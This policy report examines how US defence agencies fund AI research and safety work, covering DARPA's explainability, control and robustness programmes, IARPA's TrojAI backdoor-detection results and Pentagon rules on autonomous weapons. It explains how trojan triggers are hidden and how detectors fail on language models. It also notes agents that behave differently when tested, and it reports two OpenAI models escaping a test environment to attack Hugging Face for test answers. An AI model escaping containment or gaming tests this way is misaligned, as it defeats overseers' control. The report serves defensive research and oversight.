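Howell, Rathje and colleagues came closer to an experiment in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024). They studied the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies have given research grants to small firms since 1982. The Air Force traditionally asked for something very specific, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

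In both kinds of competition, several officials scored each proposal separately on the technology, the team and the commercial prospects. The proposals with the highest totals won, and the budget determined the cutoff. A firm just below the cutoff is probably very similar to one just above it, so the narrow losers show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners without a grant. The famous cases lack such a comparison. The economists could make it because the Air Force gave them its confidential scores and the names of losing firms. One of the four economists, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force.

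The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant. The economists followed them until January 2023. Winning an open grant raised a firm's chance of later getting an ordinary Pentagon contract by 11.4 percentage points, its chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and its chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a tightly specified grant had no positive effect on any of these, even though its first phase was worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open grant. It may have made firms more likely to win further grants of the same kind, but the evidence for that is weak. All these estimates have wide margins of error, and the economists advise caution about the size of the effect on contracts.

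The open competitions attracted somewhat different firms, including more from places such as Silicon Valley, so the type of applicant could explain the result. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had first applied for a specified grant and later for an open one, and found that an open grant still raised the chance of a Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. Specified competitions with looser wording also led to more patents than those with narrow wording. Openness itself therefore seems to help, although the effect on venture capital was less clear among the firms that had applied to both.

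The best-known winner is Anduril, which makes military drones and software and won its first government contract, an open grant, in 2019. By 2023 it had won at least $756 million in further contracts. Like other famous successes, Anduril would prove little about the effect of the grants without a comparison to firms that narrowly lost.

The economists think open grants work partly because a winner can show investors that a very large customer is interested. The Air Force encouraged firms to adapt something they were already developing for private buyers. The programme pays for applied work, and the first phase of an open grant lasts only three months. So the study is better evidence that a small military grant can help a young company grow than that military money creates new fields of technology.

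The specified grants, which had poor results, dictated what the firm should make. A safety condition could leave that choice to the firm and only require it to test the result. Howell and colleagues did not study conditions of that sort, so their findings do not show whether attaching one to research money would also lead to poor results.

### Company laboratories and public budgets

The language models that now lead the market came from company laboratories. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, and companies have since paid to train larger and larger versions. This work built on decades of publicly funded research, some of it military. But defence agencies did not pay to turn the research into a product that more than a billion people use.

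DARPA's budget is now small by comparison. Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts DARPA's proposed research on computing, networking and software at $1.47 billion for 2026, about a third of the agency's budget. That total covers twelve areas, including AI, electronics and cybersecurity, so DARPA probably spends well under $1.47 billion on AI research. The total might not include programmes in biology or materials that merely use AI.

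Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times DARPA's budget for the whole year, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company had an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $17.6 billion. At that rate, it spends as much as DARPA's annual computing budget in about eight days. The comparison overstates the company's research spending, since the $17.6 billion also covers the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and it is only one of several frontier AI companies.

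This gap also makes the crowding-in estimate less useful for AI today. If companies spend $100 billion a year on a technology and the government spends $1 billion, the estimate, taken literally, implies that another $100 million of public money would lead companies to add $5 billion or more, which is hard to believe. The estimate comes from industries in which public money was usually a larger share of the total, and it probably does not hold when that share is tiny.

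DARPA has also become a smaller part of the Pentagon's research budget. Adjusted for inflation, its funding hardly changed between 1996 and 2021, while the total budget grew. The first two rows below come from the Congressional Research Service. The last two compare DARPA's figures with the totals in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). "Science and technology" covers categories 6.1 to 6.3.

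| Fiscal year | DARPA's budget | Share of all Pentagon research and development | Share of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.27 billion | 6.4% | – |
| 2021 | $3.50 billion | 3.3% | 20.8% |
| 2026 | $4.32 billion | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| 2027 (request) | $5.04 billion | 2.3% | 20.0% |

These totals leave out "mandatory" money, which does not come through the annual spending bills. Including it would raise the Pentagon's 2027 research request from $218.8 billion to $343.7 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, mandatory money makes up $350 billion of the department's $1.45 trillion total request.

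DARPA still receives about a fifth of the Pentagon's early-stage research money (the table's last column), as it has for most of this century. Its share of all Pentagon research and development spending (the column before) fell because spending on later stages, such as prototypes and upgrades, grew faster. So a safety condition on DARPA's programmes would reach a good part of the Pentagon's early research, but a shrinking part of everything the Pentagon develops.

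Much of the new money for autonomous systems goes to those later stages. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, listed under component development and prototypes, rises from $226 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027. All but $1 billion is mandatory money, so Congress may well provide less. Basic research across the Pentagon would fall from $2.68 billion in 2025 to $2.14 billion in 2027. The Army's three budget lines specifically for early AI research totalled $68 million in 2026. It requests nothing for them in 2027, though some of the work may continue under other headings.

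### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon now buys much of its most advanced AI from companies. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies for language models, AI agents and cloud computing (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It then planned to give a generative AI tool, GenAI.mil, to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors.

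In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". It left out Anthropic, which was disputing limits on military use with the Pentagon.

Unlike with speech recognition, the companies had already finished much of the research when the Pentagon bought the result. A condition on research funding would have come too late to affect how they had trained their models. The Pentagon can still put conditions in a purchase contract, but their force depends on how much the company needs the sale. The full $200 million is only slightly more than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue alone probably understates the Pentagon's bargaining power, because a company may also want the contract for other reasons, such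 as prestige or the prospect of larger orders.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using that power in a bill that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who can access their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. Vincent describes the bill as a way to enforce safety standards before Congress passes any wider AI law. Its requirements would apply to purchases, which now make up most of the Pentagon's dealings with frontier companies,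 but not to research grants.

### Where a research funder still has influence

DARPA can no longer steer general-purpose language models by funding them. *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives two reasons. The first is that AI has so many commercial uses that companies do much of the leading research themselves, outside the reach of government funders. The second is that AI models are easy to copy. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked, the company could not control where copies went, and a funder would have found it just as hard to enforce conditions on the people who had them.

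A funder has more influence through the researchers it helps train. Companies still hire many researchers trained at universities, partly on public grants, and defence agencies may soon provide a larger share of that money. The National Science and Technology Council reports that the president's proposed 2026 budget would cut computing research at the National Science Foundation from $1.96 billion to $836 million, while DARPA's would grow. DARPA and the rest of the Pentagon would together account for 39% of federal computing research, up from 30% in 2025. The council warns that final spending may differ, but if Congress made even part of this shift, defence agencies would have more say over which problems doctoral students learn to work on. Requiring safety work on university projects would then train some of the people AI companies later hire, though this route into industry is slow, as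 it was for the founders of Dragon Systems.

Money also goes further on problems that companies neglect. A $10 million grant means much more in a field with a few dozen researchers than in training large models. The Institute for Progress argues that competition may lead AI companies to spend too little on protecting their models from cyberattack and espionage, and to keep what they learn to themselves. DARPA could fund public demonstrations that every company can use, pay to turn an early method into free software, or bring companies together to share warnings and good practice. The institute's argument dates from 2023 and rests on economic reasoning, not measurement. Companies now pay for a good deal of safety research, so an agency would have to keep checking which problems they still neglect.

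In military robotics the Pentagon has a different kind of power, because it is often the only large buyer. Unlike a chatbot company, a company that builds armed drones usually can't do without the military. Anduril, for instance, was one of two companies chosen in 2024 to go ahead with a new type of drone aircraft for the Air Force, in a programme worth $6 billion. The Pentagon can impose safety conditions on such a company with little risk that it will turn down the work. It is less clear how far those conditions would reach into civilian products. Methods for navigation and recognising obstacles might carry over, as they did after the driverless races, but rules about weapons would not.

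Finally, a funder can influence even companies that take none of its money, through tests such as the speech evaluations that AT&T joined. Prize money is a weaker incentive than it used to be. DARPA now offers prizes of up to $10 million, an amount that Anthropic took in about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Institute for Progress acknowledges the problem and suggests that DARPA share the cost of larger prizes with other agencies or with companies. University teams and small firms would presumably still compete for $10 million, as they did for smaller prizes in the desert races. A frontier company would need another reason to take part, such as a customer who asks to see its score.

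The Pentagon could be that customer, but its 2027 budget request for testing is mixed. It is asking for $3.83 billion to develop testing technology, up from $961 million in ordinary appropriations in 2026. That covers all kinds of equipment, and the Pentagon's summary does not give the amount for AI. The separate account for operational testing and evaluation, which pays for independent checks on whether equipment works in realistic conditions, would fall from $336 million to $112 million.

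## What safety research do defence agencies already fund?

Since 2017, DARPA and IARPA have spent some of their money on AI safety problems that companies neglect, which is where public money is most useful. They have paid researchers to explain why a model made a decision, to find faults that somebody has hidden in a model, and to defend models against deceptive inputs. In June 2026, DARPA launched AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness that involves the frontier AI companies.

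These programmes all fund safety research, but none of them requires teams working on other subjects, such as drone navigation, to do any safety work.

### Explaining a model's decisions

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The programme aimed to help users understand and manage AI systems, and trust them to the right degree. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions a user might want to ask such a system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

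*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists three technical strategies that DARPA proposed: deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. For software that recognises vehicles in camera images, deep explanation would mean training the neural network so that its internal features match things people can name, such as wheels or a gun barrel. An interpretable model is built with a structure that a person can follow, such as a short chain of yes-or-no questions. In model induction, researchers leave the original software unchanged, observe how its answers vary with different images, and fit a simpler model that imitates it, though the simpler model may give the same answers for different reasons.

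Some of the most useful findings were discouraging. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle, and their behaviour was difficult to explain. People in the experiments formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how the AI worked, which were often hard to correct. These findings come from one team, but researchers have little reason to exaggerate the failings of systems they were paid to explain.

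Matt Turek, who managed XAI in its last years, told CSIS that first impressions also distort trust. People tend to trust a system too much after a good start and too little after a bad one. He suggested planning a user's first encounters with a system to correct for this. A persuasive explanation can do harm when the system is wrong. Language models make this problem worse because they readily produce explanations that may be unrelated to how they reached an answer. Turek thought in 2024 that a lot of work remained.

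XAI also supported research into the inner workings of models. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes one such method, network dissection, which matches activity in a network's middle layers with concepts people recognise. If part of the vehicle software responds mainly to tracks, researchers can label it a track detector and check whether it also responds to railway lines.

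### Finding sabotage in a finished model

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with deliberate sabotage of AI models. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a fault that an attacker hides in a model, for instance by adding altered examples to its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. Software that identifies vehicles might recognise every tank except those with a small green star on the turret, and ordinary tests would not reveal this unless they happened to include the star.

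*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of IARPA's TrojAI programme. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started the research in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more types of model and included removing trojans as well as detecting them. The teams concentrated on models that were already trained, because most buyers receive those. An organisation that downloads a model or buys one from a vendor usually can't inspect the training data.

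The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained sets of models, some clean and some with trojans. Funded research teams wrote software to tell them apart. NIST ran this software on models the teams had not seen and published the scores on a public leaderboard. The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

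Most detectors relied on one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the researchers had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger from the misbehaviour it would cause. The software starts with an arbitrary pattern, adds it to many images, and keeps adjusting it to make the model more likely to give a chosen wrong answer. If a small pattern can make the model label almost any image a "school bus", the model may contain a trojan. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

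A recovered trigger is more useful if a person can recognise it. Researchers in the programme therefore built a tool that used an image generator to turn a rough trigger into a clearer picture, and it came second in a 2024 competition. A hundred people looked at the results and tried to identify each trigger from eight options. For a clownfish patch, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did for a texture like elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The tool had described that texture as a plate of food with a banana on it. The researchers had built the tool for patches, and most other entries also did badly on textures.

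The results for language models varied with the kind of trojan. In a 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely, and the worst was about the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar experiment with earlier question-answering models found only a slight drop. Still, a trigger that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker who can try many times, so a high score on reliable trojans gives limited reassurance.

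Another experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes usually detected when a trojan was active, with an average score of 0.935, and in most cases the signal was clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But training a probe requires examples of the trigger, so researchers can only use probes to study trojans they already know about.

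The programme also found "natural" trojans that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a hidden trigger. Some of the tools built to detect sabotage can therefore also find ordinary design faults that could cause accidents.

TrojAI did not solve the problem it was created to solve. Detectors built for image software often failed on language software without much more development. Methods for removing trojans reduced the danger but could not guarantee that a model was clean. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models a "security crisis" because these models accept too many possible inputs to search, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They consider traditional detection obsolete for such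 models. The perfect scores of 2024 do not contradict this, because those tests used much simpler triggers.

### Deceptive inputs and mathematical guarantees

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme (GARD), announced in 2019, studied attacks on models that nobody had sabotaged in advance. It funded defences against physical attacks, such as adversarial patches, and digital ones, such as faint noise added to sensor data. Turek told CSIS that GARD's teams had created new algorithms, some with Google researchers, and had released tools that anyone could use.

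Better defences make known attacks less likely to work, but they do not prove that no attack can succeed. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, tried to obtain proofs for software that learns. It used formal methods, in which researchers describe a program mathematically and then prove statements about everything it could do. DARPA had used these methods on conventional software in an earlier programme, HACMS.

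Engineers could test an aircraft's steering system in a million simulated encounters with another aircraft and find no collision, yet the next encounter might cause one. Unlike ordinary testing, a proof could cover every encounter within stated limits, such as all approaches below a certain speed with sensors accurate to within ten metres. If a sensor is off by 20 metres, the proof no longer applies.

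Assured Autonomy produced a machine-learning system for avoiding other aircraft, which its researchers tested on a real aircraft. Turek carefully described the achievement as the ability to make assured statements about "certain classes" of learning algorithms. A comparable proof is much harder to state for a language model that advises a commander, because the model can fail in ways that nobody has defined mathematically, while failure to avoid a collision is clearly defined.

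### Judgement, delegation and measurement

Later DARPA programmes have looked at decisions with no agreed right answer. The In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, studies triage, where experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. Researchers measure the traits that guide a trusted person's choices, such as willingness to take risks, and build software that decides in a similar way. They then test whether people are more willing to delegate to software that reflects their own priorities.

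Willingness to delegate is a flawed measure of safety, because a medic may hand over a decision to software whose choices match her own, even if both are wrong. XAI's experience with misplaced trust suggests that researchers should check the quality of the decisions separately.

ASIMOV, which began in 2024, is developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous system and how ready the system is to handle it. For example, a tank in an empty desert should count as an easier case than a tank beside a hospital. Such a scale could help a commander decide where not to use a system, if people with different moral views can agree on the scores.

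Two other programmes concern how AI systems are evaluated. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do, because a good score on one test may be a poor guide to performance on the next task. SABER, announced in 2025, is meant to build a team of experts who attack battlefield AI systems under realistic conditions to find their weaknesses. SABER comes closest to a check on other people's projects, but setting up the team does not by itself oblige any developer to submit a system to it.

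### AI Forge

AI Forge began as a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests commercial AI models. FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* had earlier urged the White House to make AI assurance and security a research priority in the plan and suggested a role for DARPA.

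In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out as fifteen research challenges, five in each of three subjects. DARPA published the list on 1 June, the day the programme launched, and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. DARPA says it received nearly 130 responses.

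DARPA's first interpretability challenge is to determine which internal mechanism produced a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input was associated with the decision. Other challenges are to automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones, to trace the plans and memories of AI agents, and to judge scientific work done by AI systems that know more than the people checking it.

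The remaining interpretability challenge is to explain failures that emerge only after many steps, in systems whose internals the investigator cannot see. Suppose a software agent plans supply runs for a military base. On Monday it reads that a bridge is closed and saves a note. The bridge reopens on Wednesday, but nobody corrects the note, and on Friday the agent sends a convoy on a detour so long that it runs out of fuel. An investigator who examined only Friday's inputs would see no good reason for the detour.

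An investigator with a full record of the week could replay it with and without Monday's message. She would need many replays of each kind because the agent may behave a little differently each time. If the agent orders the detour in 90 of 100 replays with the message and in 5 of 100 without it, the message was almost certainly a cause.

She found it quickly only because she knew where to look. If the record contains 1,000 steps, replaying the week 100 times without each one takes 100,000 replays. If two steps together caused the failure, there are 499,500 pairs to test. DARPA wants methods that narrow this search, along with monitoring tools and reliable records, so that other people can test the investigator's conclusion. Finding the cause would help assign responsibility and prevent a repeat, though the agent might still fail in some other way.

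The control challenges are to make AI systems do what people intend, recognise when they are uncertain, and stay within verifiable limits. DARPA asks researchers to allow for the possibility that an agent's learned goals differ from its operators' goals. It also wants tests that predict how an agent will behave in use, since a capable agent may notice it is being tested and act differently.

The robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, and common standards for measuring robustness. The challenge on poisoned data addresses the same subject as TrojAI but takes a different approach. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee clean data for models trained on much of the internet, so it asks for models that can tolerate some poisoned data.

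Another robustness challenge is securing systems that keep learning after deployment, because an enemy can feed them bad data for as long as they are in use. DARPA "takes the position" that the military benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make the practice secure. A sceptical outside reviewer might first ask whether a system should learn in the field at all, but that question is not part of AI Forge's research.

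### Short projects and shared results

Universities lead the research projects, which last up to a year. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year of between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The limit for the first round was $1.5 million, including labour and overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Computing costs are separate, and the programme is supposed to give researchers access to the companies' models and large-scale computing.

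Each university could enter one proposal of up to five pages on a single challenge. A council chose which teams would present at a "pitch day" and then which would receive an award. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the contracts. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.

Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and adapt the work, including in commercial products. Companies can therefore use the results without joining the programme, but they may still want to take part to influence which problems the researchers study.

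Six awards a year at the first-round limit would cost DARPA $9 million, or about 0.2% of its 2026 budget, though that could still matter in a small research field. The awards last one year, compared with DARPA's usual three to five. A short term suits research on models that go out of date quickly, but TrojAI needed several years and many rounds of testing to establish how badly its detectors transferred from one kind of model to another. The published terms leave open how far researchers may look inside the companies' models, and most work on internal causes depends on that access.

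In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed the first round as closed. A later version of the GovSignals page set out the agenda for a second round, with a schedule due on 23 October, but named no winners of the first. The new agenda has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. CAISI is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its agreements with AI developers are voluntary.

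AI Forge therefore shows what the government and the companies consider important, but it can't yet show whether the research works.

### Would companies do this research anyway?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that the problems it addresses "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so receive too little money and attention from industry. Turek told CSIS in 2024 that a company can look for a quick business opportunity and choose where to offer its product, while an enemy may force the military to use AI in places it would not have chosen. A summarising tool that is good enough for an office may be far from good enough to recommend a strike.

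In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues more broadly that the science of assurance is a collective good. A company that funds a better way to test models bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, and competition pushes all of them to spend on more capable models first. ARI's example is an incident that OpenAI announced in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the test answers.

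The incident shows that containment can fail at a leading company, but not that the company had spent too little on it, since twice the money might not have solved the problem. The incident also gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to fix the fault.

DARPA's own case has a similar tension, because it expects research on these subjects to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government, and faster adoption is worth money to the companies that sell it. The word "immediate" resolves part of the tension, since a company may be unwilling to wait several years for the benefit. DARPA's argument is also stronger for some challenges than others. Banks and hospitals want agents that resist malicious instructions, so companies can charge for that. Few private customers need a system that keeps learning while a foreign army tries to corrupt its data. Shared benchmarks are useful to everybody,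 but no company can keep the benefit to itself.

The eight companies agreed that the fifteen problems were important. But they would benefit from government-funded research that they can use for free, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would not have paid for it themselves. Neither DARPA nor ARI gives figures for what companies already spend on each problem, so nobody can say how much of this research duplicates work in company laboratories.

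### Where the results went

The best-documented transfer is from GARD. DARPA gave some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them for military use, and released others to the public. Google researchers helped develop some of the defences. But Turek did not name a military system or commercial product that relies on the tools, and the publicly released ones may not be in use.

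DARPA's XAI programme mainly influenced other researchers. The abbreviation dates from 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* repeats an earlier survey's finding that it became popular after DARPA published its account of the programme. In May 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing posted a summary of the programme on its website, titled Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022). This suggests that people who test finished equipment were interested in the programme, but not that they used its methods.

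TrojAI left public datasets, a leaderboard and many publications. Researchers around the world could use its data to develop new methods, but Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more involvement from the research community. The programme also depended on industry in a way that DARPA's early speech research did not. It could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, because the teams needed a model whose weights they could examine.

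Assured Autonomy got as far as a flight test. Even after a successful demonstration, an aircraft manufacturer would need a regulator's approval before selling a collision-avoidance system based on the programme's research.

There is fairly good evidence that these programmes influenced research, but little evidence that they made particular products safer. This is partly to be expected of early-stage research. Speech recognition, for example, took more than twenty years to get from the Bakers' student work to a popular product. Safety methods may also be harder to trace, because a company can use a published one without announcing it.

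They also appeal to fewer teams than a new capability does. Teams will want to adopt a better speech recogniser when they learn of one, as the shared speech tests showed, but using a better trojan detector takes time and computing for a check that will usually find nothing, and a team's funder may be measuring something else.

Turek estimated in 2024 that about 70% of DARPA's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. They include the air combat programme, in which AI software flew a modified F-16. Only a small part of that total is devoted to safety, and the researchers publish their results in the hope that others will use them. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before organisations use them in critical systems. IARPA can recommend such testing, but a Pentagon project will scan its model for trojans only if its managers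 choose to or a rule requires it.

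## What do current rules require of military AI research?

The Pentagon has many rules about AI, but most of them take effect when it develops a weapon, buys a model or puts a system into service. By then, a company laboratory may already be using the research. The rules also differ in force. Some are acts of Congress, others are departmental policies that officials can waive, and a few are only advice.

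### Principles for all AI, and guidelines for prototypes

The Pentagon's broadest rules are five ethical principles, which it adopted in February 2020 on the recommendation of an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must remain responsible for what an AI system does, try to limit unintended bias, and understand how the system works and where its data came from. Engineers must test whether it is safe, secure and effective, and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

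The principles cover development as well as use, but they concern the Pentagon's own AI capabilities and call for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". A 6.1 project on how neural networks learn has no defined use, so nobody could say which safety test it had to pass. Its researchers could still follow the principles in spirit, for instance by keeping good records of their data.

In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, turned the principles into guidelines for its own AI prototypes, with questions to ask during planning, development and deployment. Before work starts, for example, a team should ask whether AI is better than a simpler method, who could be harmed if the system fails, and how users would return to the old way of working. A company with a tool for predicting engine failures would have to consider what happens if a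 mechanic trusts a wrong prediction. These questions would suit many research projects too, but the unit mostly deals with companies that already have a product.

The principles still had official standing at the end of 2025. In the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered a new framework for assessing AI models and required it to cover compliance with the principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The innovation unit's guidelines never had the force of a directive, and their standing in late 2026 is unclear. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership ordered a revision of its AI policy guidance, which could change how officials apply both the principles and the guidelines.

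In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, published a report on whether Pentagon AI projects follow the department's principles. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always keep closely to the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) adds that the office overseeing AI was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished. These figures deserve some caution because Bureaucracy Times is a little-known website. If they are roughly right, the Pentagon would struggle to extend its present checks to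 thousands of research grants without hiring more people.

### Approval for autonomous weapons

The strictest rule, Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". Its purpose, in the passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The causes of failure it lists include coding errors, malfunctions, human error and enemy cyberattacks, so it covers both accidents and security.

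The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Commanders and operators must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can study an area, decide to send an autonomous weapon there, and let it select its targets without a person approving each shot.

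*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes the two approvals required. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. The same officials must give a second approval before the armed forces use the weapon, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the requirements for an urgent military need.

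Work on a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself might begin with a university study of why recognition software confuses tanks with buses. A company might then use the results to build a better camera system. Neither the study nor the camera system needs approval under the directive. The first approval is required when the Pentagon wants to start formal development of the armed drone, and projects in categories 6.1 and 6.2 come before that point. If the company sells the same camera software for delivery vans, the directive never applies to it.

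Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the reviews are. When asked about them, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon can extend a waiver past its expected end without telling Congress again.

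On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so some details of the approvals may have changed since. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions needed only an update, though people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not especially worried about a new version, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

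One rule in NSPM-11 does mention development. It bars national security agencies from "developing or using" AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The rule forbids certain purposes but does not require safety work from teams whose purposes are permitted.

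### DARPA's advisers on ethics

Unlike the directive, DARPA's work on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) can begin while a manager is still designing a research programme. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed DARPA's handling of these questions as an open issue for Congress. In 2024 DARPA appointed Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, to a new trial post of ELSI visiting scholar.

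Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, explained the aim in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She said staff should ask what a programme would do to a complex society if it succeeded, and what they could learn along the way that policymakers would need. Her example was ARPANET, DARPA's forerunner of the internet, where people working on the project foresaw online games but not social media. Asking early therefore has limits, because nobody could have written a useful safety test for social media in 1969. But a team can still record what it learns about possible harms, which could help policymakers, who Tompkins thought often have too little information to do anything except accept a technology or ban it.

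DARPA's *Visiting Scholar* (2024), the advertisement for the next scholar, describes a full-time, one-year job. The scholar would give expert advice as programmes took shape, do independent research and help decide how DARPA organises its ELSI work. They would work with programme managers, other ELSI advisers and outside research teams. The listed duties do not include the power to demand a test, delay an award or stop a project. The advertisement may not list every power, but DARPA's programme managers and leadership normally make those decisions.

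Time was another limit. DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024) notes that the agency starts about 50 programmes a year. A scholar who tried to cover them all would have about a week for each, with no time left for programmes already under way or for their own research. Other advisers shared the work, but one person could not have reviewed every programme in depth.

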